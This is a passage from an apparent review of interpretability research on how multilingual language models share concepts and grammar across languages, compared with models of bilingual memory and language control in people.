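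The overlap reached up to 50%, and it was greater for concepts found in more of the languages, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Features also overlapped between different concepts, by 13.9% on average, which is a rough baseline for the overlap to expect without a shared concept. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was 40.6%. Many languages express the two together, as French does in "il" ("he"), so concepts that merely tend to occur together can also overlap substantially.

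Llama-3 and Aya-23 showed similar amounts of overlap between languages for most concepts. The logit lens showed less English in Aya-23 than in models trained mostly on English, so how much a model favours English words may not depend on how much it shares grammatical features across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text can form general grammatical concepts even if the text is split very unevenly between languages.

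To test whether the probes depended on shared features, the researchers removed features and retested the probes. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was among the top 32 in at least two languages. Removing all of these from Llama-3 reduced the probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter reduced it to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a small number of widely shared features.

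However, a probe is separate from the model, and the information it detects may play no role in what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had Llama-3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature's activity very high or very low. They tested one feature each for tense, number and gender, leaving out gender for Turkish, which doesn't have it. They used the same probes to judge whether the translation had changed as intended, for instance from present to past. Changing one feature was often enough to do this, although for some concepts it often was not. Changes to one concept seldom affected the others.

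On more natural sentences, the edits sometimes failed or produced nonsense. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the edits for each concept and language. A feature that needs a different strength in Turkish than in French is still shared, but the model doesn't use it in quite the same way in both languages. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the translations, which is another reason not to assume that a model uses everything it represents.

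### Changing the languages in the training data

Haiku and Llama-3 were both trained on a lot of English, so studying them can't show whether the shared representations in the middle layers depend on it. To find out, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The main models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. In four of them, English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20% of the training text, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. A fifth was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. All of the models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of the five languages, so that differences between them would come from the training text.

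The researchers scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across languages. If $p_l$ is the proportion of the sequences activating feature *f* that are in language *l*, the score is the entropy of these proportions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

| Sequences that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| all French | 0 |
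| 80% French, 20% English | 0.31 |
| half French, half English | 0.43 |
| equal shares of all five languages | 1 |

They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This happened with every mixture, including the one that was 90% English. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in Haiku when they compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations. They also found more overlap in Haiku than in a smaller model.

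In the model trained without English, the average peaked in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues compare its curve with that of the 20% model, which they label English-dominant although English had no larger share there than any other language. A comparison with the 90% model is more useful because it shows the same rise and fall at both extremes. The model trained without English cannot connect French and Chinese through English, so English is not necessary for shared features to form. A model that has learned mostly English may still route other languages through it.

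Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared middle a fundamental property of the architecture, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the smaller, four-layer models they trained, all layers had similar scores. They take this as a sign that a model needs a minimum size to develop a shared middle. But the four-layer models learned from translated short stories instead of web text, so the training data could also be the cause.

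Like the Jaccard index, the score measures only activity, so features for digits or names also count as shared. A few features in the last layers help select the output language. They are active on more than half of all the tokens in one language, so they weigh heavily in the average and could explain why the score falls in those layers, even if much of the shared meaning is still present.

#### Where a shared circuit is missing

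The attribution graphs for individual prompts mostly agreed with the scores. When a model had to supply a content word, such as "seasons" after a list of the four seasons, the middle layers contained groups of features common to all five languages. For prepositions and determiners, the model relied mainly on features specific to one language. Schut and colleagues had found the same division with the logit lens, but the evidence from attribution graphs does not depend on finding an English equivalent for each word. The division is also compatible with Brinkmann and colleagues' results, since a model can use the same feature for the plural in several languages and still use language-specific features for prepositions and determiners.

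In a test that closely resembles the Haiku example, the researchers asked models for the opposite of "men". The model trained on 90% English answered wrongly in some languages. The graphs for those languages lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in English, and they contained features that copied "men" from the prompt. In Arabic, the group appeared once the share of English was down to 50%. When the researchers added the group to the Arabic computation and weakened the copying, the model gave the right answer.

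So a model can have a shared circuit that input in some languages fails to activate, and the amount of training text in a language seems to affect this. The researchers tried a range of strengths for the repair and chose one that worked, which makes it weaker evidence. Arabic was also at a disadvantage because, even with the balanced tokenizer, its words often broke into meaningless pieces that the first few layers had to put back together. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connections were from its tokens to the features needed for the answer (a correlation of −0.82).

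### How the dictionary affects the count

All of these counts depend on the autoencoder's dictionary as well as on the language model. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. To check the one for Llama-3, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. English and French both scored 0.93, Turkish 0.85 and Chinese 0.81, on a scale where 1 means the model predicted as well as with its original activations and 0 means it did no better than with them set to zero.

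The dictionary thus misses more of what the model does in Chinese, which could make the measured overlap between the languages too high or too low. A property found only in Chinese may be too rare in the training text to get its own feature. It then ends up in the error term, and the remaining features overstate how similar the languages are. A large dictionary also often splits one property into several narrow features. If English text activates one of these and Chinese text another, the shared property is not counted as overlap. Because of this splitting, Lindsey and colleagues regard the sharing they detect as a lower bound.

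An unbalanced dictionary could also hide a difference between Llama-3 and Aya-23, because Brinkmann and colleagues used the same English-heavy text for both. Harrasse and colleagues trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language to avoid this problem. Differences between dictionaries may also have contributed to the large gap in overlap that Bogdanov and Huang found between Gemma and Llama.

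Harrasse and colleagues report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to German, French, Arabic or Chinese were also specific to English, depending on the training mixture. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could meet this condition for two languages only if exactly half of the sequences were in each, which can't be true of most features. The published percentages must therefore come from some other calculation, and they are not a reliable measure of sharing.

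### Partial overlap and de Groot's features

De Groot's distributed feature model treats a word's meaning as a set of features, some of which its translation shares. The findings from language models have the same general form. In Haiku, 20 of 27 features were active in all three languages. The other seven may reflect differences in meaning, since French "petit" and Chinese "小" can both describe someone young, as in a younger brother, which English "small" normally doesn't. They could also appear if the dictionary had split one meaning into several features, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

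De Groot's features also differ in kind from Haiku's. Hers are components of a word's meaning. Haiku's 27 features include some for small size, which could be such components, but also some for the task of finding an antonym and for the upcoming answer. Features for the past tense or the plural belong to grammar, which her model does not cover. A closer match to her model would be to compare the features that "flower" and "fleur" each activate at their own positions in a sentence.

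De Groot's model predicts more overlap for concrete words than for abstract ones, and none of these experiments compares the two. The operand edits in Haiku used size and heat, which people everywhere can see or feel. Her model predicts the most sharing for meanings like these, so the success of the edits provides little evidence about abstract words such as "justice".

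## Swapping concepts between prompts to test what is shared

A feature that is active in two languages, or an English word that appears in a middle layer under the logit lens, may have no effect on what a model writes. The edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku did change its answers, but they relied on a dictionary of features and on unnaturally high strengths. Activation patching needs neither, because a researcher copies a whole latent from one run of a model into another at its normal strength and observes how the output changes.

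### Book and lemon

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching on word translation, mainly in Llama-2-7B. One version of their experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt with five German words and their Italian translations, then German "Buch" ("book") and the quotation mark that opens the Italian answer. Save the latent at that quotation mark after one chosen layer.
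2. Start a second run on a prompt with five French words and their Chinese translations, then French "citron" ("lemon") and an opening quotation mark.
3. When this run reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the latent at its final quotation mark with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the probabilities for the next token.

Dumas and colleagues copied a latent from one prompt into another at every layer, for 200 pairs of prompts. The copied latent could change the meaning of the answer, its language, both or neither.

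| Layer of the copied latent | Most probable answer | Meaning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | "limone" | lemon | Italian |
| about 17–31 | "libro" | book | Italian |

"Limone" appears in neither prompt. By layer 12, the saved latent contains the request for Italian but not yet the meaning "book". The later layers take the meaning from the rest of the second prompt, which still contains "citron". Before layer 12, the latent seems to contain nothing specific to the translation. Copying it at those layers from a prompt of random words in random languages did no harm, as long as the layout was the same.

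The "limone" phase was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, so these models may work out language and meaning at closer to the same time. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual questions by Fierro and colleagues, in which the content entered before the language.

### Stored together or separately

The remaining possible answer was "书", the Chinese for "book". To get it, Dumas and colleagues replaced the latent at the last token of "citron" with the one at the last token of "Buch", at the chosen layer and all later ones. Llama-2 then answered "书" with high probability, provided the replacement began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the latents at the end of the prompt already encoded the meaning "lemon".

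Two hypotheses can explain these results, since under either one a latent from "Buch" could lead to "书". If the model stores meaning and language separately, the latent for "Buch" is roughly a sum, $z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{German}}$, and the model needs one procedure per output language to turn concepts into words, or 10 for ten languages. If it stores them together, the latent represents an inseparable "German book", and the model needs a procedure for every ordered pair of languages, or 90 for ten languages.

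The hypotheses differ on what happens when the researcher averages latents for one concept across languages. Under separate storage, an average over *k* prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

If the model stores concepts separately from language, averaging blurs only the language part and leaves the concept intact. Under joint storage, the average mixes several different things, none of which the model's procedures can handle, so the probability of "书" should fall.

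When Dumas and colleagues averaged over five prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input words and five different output languages, the probability of the right Chinese word rose. Averaging over five German-Italian prompts with different examples did not raise it, so the gain came from the variety of languages. They suggest that the average acts like a majority vote, which corrects for languages where the model connects a word to its concept poorly. Averaging also helped in Llama-2-70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

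They also inserted averaged latents into prompts that asked for a definition. Llama-2's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as when it received the word normally, or slightly closer. Latents from translation prompts worked about as well as latents from definition prompts, so the model seems to represent a concept similarly for both tasks.

These results are strong evidence against fully joint storage. However, one of the five input words was Chinese, the language of the answer, which could have contributed to the gain. Averaging would also preserve the meaning just as well if Llama-2 converted every word into English "book", so the experiment cannot distinguish a concept common to all languages from an English pivot.

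### Tests on newer models

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps. They applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and used 398 nouns, including abstract ones. They averaged over up to 42 language pairs, leaving out English and both languages of the receiving prompt. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, whereas Dumas and colleagues checked only the first token, which "organ" and "organizer" may share. For most language pairs, the model produced the intended word at least as accurately with patching as it did when translating that word normally.

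To test for an English pivot, Körner and colleagues also took latents from prompts in which the model only had to repeat an English word. If the shared format were English, these latents should have worked best. Early in training, they did work best when the answer was in English. For Chinese and Russian answers, they did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training text was English except for other languages included by accident, the English latents generally still worked better later in training. How English the shared format is may therefore depend on the training data.

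Native speakers checked many of the answers and found that some of the gains came from correcting wrong word senses or copied words. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM normally translated it as "avocado", but with averaged latents from other languages it gave the expected "attorney". In most other languages, the word for lawyer does not also mean avocado, so the average contained only the shared sense. The model also normally copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but gave "tower" after patching. The majority vote that Dumas and colleagues describe may partly consist of such corrections. These corrections fit the sense model of bilingual memory.

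Longer texts are harder to test because the answer has many tokens. Qian and Scherrer avoided this with multiple-choice reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the final latent from the successful prompt gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A latent from an unrelated question never did much better than chance. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same contrast. But the answers were the letters A to D, which are the same in every language, so the latent may have contained only the chosen letter.

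*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studied whole-sentence translation by patching attention heads, the parallel units through which a layer draws on earlier positions. In Gemma-3-12B, the heads that mattered for the output language were mostly different from those that mattered for keeping the meaning. Of the heads in the top 5% for either role, 13% were in the top 5% for both (a Jaccard index of 0.13). Signals from the meaning heads also worked in other translation directions with little loss. However, these signals cause the model to preserve meaning in general and do not contain the meaning of any particular sentence.

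Other heads do carry the content. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads that copy whole words and heads that copy single tokens. Disabling the word-copying heads in Llama-2-7B damaged translation and the production of English synonyms and antonyms, but the model could still copy text verbatim. Disabling a procedure dedicated to one pair of languages should not affect English synonyms, so this result also counts against joint storage.

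### One direction for grammar

Grammar allows a narrower test, because many grammatical distinctions have only two values. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in the latents that controls such a distinction. They tested four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters in 15 languages, though not every construction exists in every language.

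Take "the man near the cabinet", which requires "is", and "the men near the cabinet", which requires "are". If *b* is a latent from the singular sentence, *s* the matching latent from the plural one and *a* a direction of length one, the edited latent is

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

The edit replaces only the part of *b* that lies along *a* with the matching part of *s*. If *b* is (1, 2), *s* is (5, 7) and *a* is (1, 0), the result is (5, 2). Training adjusts *a* until this edit makes the model prefer "are". The researchers then apply the direction learned from English to Italian or Bulgarian sentences without further training.

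They did this for agreement between subject and verb, for the choice of "he" or "she" after a name, and for sentences such as "I know what she saw", where "what" stands for the missing object. In all three cases, directions learned in one language affected the same construction in other languages more than they affected unrelated constructions or random word choices. For agreement and the missing object, the effect largely held when the researchers changed the words the model had to choose between, so the directions did not simply encode particular translations.

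Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Syntactic distance predicted transfer at all nine sentence positions analyzed, while being in the same language family had a less consistent effect. But languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and cognates, and Boguraev and colleagues could not separate these effects.

Languages acted as hubs, both giving and receiving transfer, and those most similar to the rest were the strongest hubs. The researchers had expected languages with more training text to pass on their mechanisms more readily, but found little sign of this. The correlation between a language's amount of training text and its strength as a hub was 0.23 for agreement and 0.20 for missing objects, but 0.72 for pronouns.

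That is weak evidence that quantity doesn't matter, because it comes from one model, mGPT, and from 7 to 13 languages per construction. The researchers also estimated quantity from document counts in a public web collection. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes mGPT's training text as balanced across languages. If so, those counts are a poor guide to what the model was trained on.

### From grammar to word meanings

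Grammar and meaning can come apart within a single translation. *Separating Syntax from Language* combines a prompt asking for "the green car" in French with one asking for "the red chair" in Dutch. French normally continues with the noun, "voiture", and Dutch with the adjective, "rode". When the researchers copied the final latent from the Dutch prompt into the French one, Llama 3 8B changed its answer in three steps:

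- at layer 14 to "verte", a French word in the Dutch position;
- from layer 17 to "groene", Dutch for "green";
- from layer 19 to "rode", Dutch for "red".

Word order thus changed first, then language, then meaning. This order held in eight of nine combinations of model and construction, although the effect on word order alone was usually small, and it was negligible in mGPT.

A result about grammatical agreement therefore may not hold for word meanings, such as the one "flower" and "fleur" share. Similar languages tend to mark number in similar ways, so a mechanism for number should transfer best between them. But a book is much the same thing in Finnish and Spanish, despite their different grammar, so how well that concept transfers should depend less on how similar the languages are.

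The evidence on nouns also suggests that the amount of training text matters. In EuroLLM, patching improved English answers most, Chinese answers less and Russian answers least, the same order as the languages' shares of the training text. This comparison is loose because it covers only three output languages, and the source words for Chinese answers included closely related Cantonese ones. No experiment has yet measured the transfer of both grammar and word meanings in the same model with the same languages.

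### Interchangeable without being identical

Most of the evidence on meaning comes from single nouns in prompts with a fixed layout. Dumas and colleagues used words for things that are easy to picture, such as books and lemons. De Groot's model predicts that the meanings of such words overlap most between languages. They did not test words with no close equivalent in the other language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

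Patching can also create states that a model would never reach on its own. No ordinary prompt produces a latent averaged over five languages, and even an unaltered latent for "Buch" is out of place in a prompt about "citron". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often create such states. Some are harmless, but others can produce the expected answer through pathways the model does not normally use.

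Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. When the planted pathways were of a detectable kind, 81 to 100% of the successes of learned directions on an English he-or-she task depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in single units. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception: when Liu and Chen barred the method from using the direction that normally controls agreement, it still sometimes succeeded, and about 30% of those successes relied on unusual activity.

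Boguraev and colleagues used similar learned directions, so the problem could affect their results. Testing transfer between languages reduces this risk somewhat, because training on English sentences does not optimize the direction to use a hidden pathway in Italian. It would not help if both languages could activate the same hidden pathway.

Even a patch that works through the normal route shows only that two latents are interchangeable for one task. In the toy model of the logit lens, for example, the output step ignored the third number, so two final latents that differed only in that number would produce the same answer. *Double Trouble* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. In its controlled models, learning a second language changed how English concepts such as "wedding dress" related to other concepts, and different second languages could shift the same concept in opposite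 directions. So two languages can share enough of a concept for translation while each still influences the rest of it.

### The closest experiments with people

Patching depends on two properties that brains lack. A researcher can read and overwrite every number in a latent, and a model produces the same latents each time it runs on the same prompt. Nobody can record the complete state that "Buch" produces in a reader, and that state would differ the next time the person read the word. Electrical stimulation and brain injury change processing directly, but they cannot insert a chosen meaning.

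In people, the closest method to swapping concepts is priming. In 2004, Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp reported that Spanish-English bilinguals used more English passives after hearing a Spanish passive. As in the grammar experiments with models, a structure from one language affected the choice of structure in another. For meaning, the closest method is masked priming between translation equivalents. But a prime adds to whatever is already active in the person's mind and makes a response faster or more likely, rather than replacing "lemon" with "book" so that the person gives the wrong word in the right language.

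Boguraev and colleagues propose using the models to choose what to test in people. If models and bilinguals use similar mechanisms, language pairs with more transfer in models should also show stronger grammatical priming in people.

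## Whether larger models share more across languages

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Most of the patching experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so they may understate how much larger models share.

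### Counting the features in common

Anthropic's researchers collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version, they listed the features in each layer that were active anywhere in the text. They calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of versions by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either.

Suppose that an English paragraph about beekeeping activates 300 features at one layer of a small model, and its French translation activates 280, including 180 of the same features. Then 300 + 280 − 180 = 400 features are active in at least one version, and the overlap is 180/400, or 0.45. But an unrelated French paragraph about income tax might also share 100 features with the English one, because almost any paragraph activates features for full stops, digits or the start of a document. The overlap between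 unrelated paragraphs is a baseline for how much overlap to expect without shared meaning.

| Invented example | Active in English | Active in French | Active in both | Active in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, translation | 300 | 280 | 180 | 400 | 0.45 |
| Small model, unrelated text | 300 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 0.20 |
| Large model, translation | 300 | 300 | 200 | 400 | 0.50 |
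| Large model, unrelated text | 300 | 300 | 150 | 450 | 0.33 |

Here the large model has more overlap between translations, but the common meaning raises its overlap only 0.17 above its baseline, compared with 0.25 in the small model. A researcher who ignored the baselines would wrongly conclude that the large model shares more meaning across languages.

Anthropic's researchers used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as their baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and it was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, most notably between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese. The languages in each of these pairs don't share an alphabet, so similar spelling can explain little of the difference between the models.

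Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap also increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might collect more accidental activations, or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. To find out which, the researchers compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Accidental activations should not have produced either difference, so the results favour the fuller representation.

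The researchers describe these results as preliminary. If they hold up, a model that makes better use of earlier sentences will score higher on whole paragraphs, which could explain some of Haiku's lead.

### What two models can show

Anthropic's announcement gives the ratio but not the two overlap values behind it or the layers and language pairs it covers. Doubling the overlap index also doesn't require doubling the number of common features. If each version activates 300 features, the index rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the number of common features rises from 100 to 171.

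The announcement does not name the smaller model either, but it is presumably the 18-layer research model on which Ameisen and colleagues developed their method. Haiku is a commercial product, so the two models could differ in training text, training length and any later tuning, as well as in size. With only two models, nobody can tell which of these differences matters.

Each model also has its own feature dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The choice of dictionary can make the measured overlap too high or too low, so part of Haiku's higher overlap could come from the difference in dictionaries. Repeating the measurement with several dictionaries per model would show how much.

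### Why small models might share more

Schut and colleagues interpret their findings as support for the opposite hypothesis, that smaller models share more across languages because larger ones have room for language-specific representations. In their logit-lens experiment, the intermediate layers of Gemma-2-27B and Mixtral-8x22B decoded to English words more often than those of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers suggest that the smaller models may have had less space for representations.

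The four models do not fit this explanation well. Aya-23-35B is half the size of Llama-3.1-70B but went through English least often. Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it is smaller than Llama only if the rest are not counted. The lens can also miss representations common to several languages, so going through English is not the same as sharing across languages.

*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, by Frederick Riemenschneider and Anette Frank, gives the hypothesis a better theoretical basis. They propose that a model with limited capacity cannot memorise everything separately in each language. One neuron for the idea of a dwelling uses less capacity than separate neurons for "house", "casa" and "Haus". They also cite Dufter and Schütze's earlier observation that too many parameters may hinder a model's multilingual performance.

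But whether a model's capacity is limited depends on how much it has to learn. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, may have no more spare capacity. The hypothesis is therefore easiest to test with models of different sizes trained on the same text.

### Different sizes in one family

Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) made this comparison in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*. They used BLOOM, an open family of models trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, in versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. All three were trained on about 341 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. For each language, they found the 50 numbers in a latent that carried the most information about a grammatical property, such as whether a word is singular or plural, and measured how many of the 50 were the same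 in other languages. The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of its training, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

Chance may explain part of this. A latent has 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest, so two random selections of 50 would overlap by 4.9% on average in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest. That difference is small, but so were some of the measured overlaps. In the fully trained smallest model, the average was 7% for grammatical case and 8% for mood. Grammatical number and gender overlapped more, so chance matters less for them.

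Two other comparisons found more sharing in larger models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for the features most strongly associated with toxic text in several languages, in versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The features for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers of both models, and the overlap was somewhat greater and more stable in the larger one. This comparison covers only one kind of content and two model sizes.

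Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether concepts have similar geometry across six languages in ten models. They fitted a linear mapping from the representations of concepts in one language to those in another, then tested it on concepts they hadn't used for fitting. The mappings were very good in the larger models. This is evidence that the geometry is similar across languages, but it doesn't show that the languages share units.

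Peng and Søgaard also found that abstract concepts aligned better than physical ones, the reverse of what De Groot's distributed feature model predicts for people. This may be because a language model trained only on text lacks the experience that gives concrete words their advantage in people.

Models of nearly the same size can also differ in how much they share across languages. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 open models with half a billion to nine billion parameters. They counted a neuron as related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output for text in that language. To measure sharing, they divided the number of neurons related to all six test languages by the average number related to a given language but not to all six. This ratio rose from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B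 and again to Qwen2.5-7B, as did scores on multilingual exams and mathematics problems.

Within groups of similar models, the correlation between the ratio and these scores averaged 0.92, but a high correlation is easy to get when a group contains only two or three generations. The ratio also counts a neuron used for five of the six languages as unshared. Still, the rise at constant size shows that something other than parameter count affects sharing, most likely changes in training. Bogdanov and Huang found a gap in feature overlap between Gemma and Llama models of similar size, which supports the same conclusion.

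#### Four layers and twelve

Depth may matter separately from the number of parameters. Multilingual scores rose and then fell in Harrasse and colleagues' 12-layer models and in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in their four-layer models, which have about 69 million parameters.

A four-layer model may have too few layers for a separate middle stage. In the 12-layer models, the layers up to layer 3 were partly occupied with reassembling split Arabic words, and a four-layer model would have almost no layers left after that. The four-layer models' simpler training text could also be the cause. Even if depth is the cause, a flat profile shows only that sharing doesn't peak in the middle layers, and the small models may still share as much overall as the larger ones.

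### How sharing develops during training

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following one model through training, because its size and design stay the same. Riemenschneider and Frank did this with BLOOM models of 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters and with a 257-million-parameter model of their own, trained on 16 languages. They translated sentences covering 200 concepts and scored how well each neuron's activity predicted each concept in each language.

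In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the scores for different languages were only weakly correlated after 1,000 training steps. After 400,000 steps they were much more strongly correlated, particularly among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Scores for the Dravidian languages of India, such as Tamil and Telugu, were also well correlated with one another although these languages use different scripts, so shared spellings cannot fully explain the correlation.

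Over the same period, the language of a text became harder to detect inside the model. At step 1,000, a simple classifier could identify the language well from the latents at any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy in the first layer was only 57%. Across the later layers, accuracy rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then rose again towards the output, where the model has to produce words in a particular language.

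Late in training, the researchers could make the model write coherent English about a concept by activating shared neurons they had identified from Spanish text about the same concept. These results are good evidence that sharing develops during training, but they don't show that limited capacity causes it. The researchers found the same general trend in all three models, whereas the capacity hypothesis predicts a difference between sizes.

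*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* reports that sharing across languages rose steadily during training only in the largest of its three BLOOM models. In the 560-million-parameter model, overlap fell almost to zero at step 600,000, near the end of training. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had a similar drop at step 400,000 but later recovered. Both models also did worse in English at these points, so the problem was not limited to sharing.

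Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment may grow reliably only above a certain model size, but they also consider that the saved copies of the models (checkpoints) may be faulty. Riemenschneider and Frank left out two checkpoints each from BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1 because they appeared corrupted. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' comparison also had only four usable checkpoints, compared with six and eight for the others, which left fewer chances to detect a drop in alignment.

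*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a milder dip. It used a crosscoder, a single feature dictionary trained on several checkpoints together, to avoid comparing separately trained dictionaries. In English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the features for subject-verb agreement already overlapped moderately after 6 billion tokens, and slightly less after 55 billion. Hindi overlapped less with the other languages, mostly through features for punctuation and brackets. Some languages may therefore keep their own representation of agreement even late in training, at least in the one middle layer tested.

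In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) kept size constant at one billion parameters across 39 models. The bilingual ones learned English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The researchers varied only the tokenizer, whose 64,000 tokens covered either 419 languages or as few as two. To measure alignment, they counted how often a sentence's true translation was its closest match among the candidates, in both directions.

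Alignment generally rose during training, especially between languages with different scripts. It also depended on the tokenizer. With the 419-language tokenizer, English and German first reached 90% alignment at layer 13, but with a tokenizer made for just those two languages, they reached it at layer 10. Two models with different tokenizers could therefore differ in alignment for reasons unrelated to size.

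Better alignment did not make one language more useful for learning another. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with a monolingual one trained on the same amount of text in the language being tested. Adding English improved performance in French, made little difference in German and slightly reduced performance in Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer they used. More alignment therefore does not guarantee more transfer, although Anthropic suggests that shared features could let Claude learn something in one language and apply it in another.

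Wang and colleagues found that BLOOM checkpoints with more overlap transferred skills better between languages. However, they measured transfer by training each checkpoint further on an English task and testing it in other languages, which is a different ability. The checkpoints where both overlap and performance collapsed would also strengthen the correlation.

### Model size and second-language proficiency

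Haiku connects its languages more closely than a smaller model does, much as links between L2 words and concepts strengthen in the Revised Hierarchical Model as a learner improves. But a model's size differs from a person's proficiency. Developers choose the number of parameters before training begins, and an untrained model has learned no language, however large it is. A person becomes more proficient through experience, with much the same brain throughout.

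In models, the effects of size and proficiency are easy to confuse because a larger model usually learns more from the same text. Researchers could separate them by comparing models of different sizes that are equally good at a language, or models of the same size that differ in how good they are at it. The Qwen generations that Chen and colleagues studied come close to the second comparison, and the more capable models among them shared more across languages.

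Checkpoints from a single model are a better counterpart to a learner's progress, but they still differ from an adult learning a second language. BLOOM learned its languages together and had no concepts at the start. Its neurons first specialised by language and then converged, moving from something like Weinreich's coordinate arrangement towards his compound one. An adult learner already has concepts and L1 words to attach new words to, so the Revised Hierarchical Model starts from something closer to the subordinate arrangement. The model and the learner may both end up with shared concepts, but a model would follow the learner's route only if it learned one language well before being trained on another.

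## Language-switching experiments with bilinguals

A bilingual who reaches two vocabularies from the same concepts has to avoid saying the word from the wrong language. The experiments with homographs and hidden translations suggest that the language not in use stays active, so when a Spanish-English speaker wants to name a cat, the concept activates both "cat" and "gato". Yet such speakers seldom switch languages accidentally in conversation.

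David Green's Inhibitory Control Model (1998) explains this by suppression. Unlike the task and decision system of BIA+, control in this model acts directly on words, making some of them less active.

### Tags, schemas and suppression

In Green's model, every word has a tag that marks its language. A speaker also has task schemas, which are plans for particular tasks, such as "name the picture in English" or "name the picture in Spanish". The schemas compete, and a general attention system strengthens the one that suits the speaker's goal. *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency* sets out what happens when a speaker who has been using Spanish has to name the next picture in English:

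1. A cue, such as a coloured frame, tells the speaker to use English, and the English schema wins over the Spanish one.
2. A picture of a cat appears, and its concept activates both "cat" and "gato".
3. The two words compete.
4. The competition triggers suppression of "gato" through its Spanish tag.

Word suppression is reactive, since it begins only when an unwanted word competes. According to *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, the suppression is proportional to how active that word is. Speakers can start controlling the schemas earlier, before they know what the picture will be.

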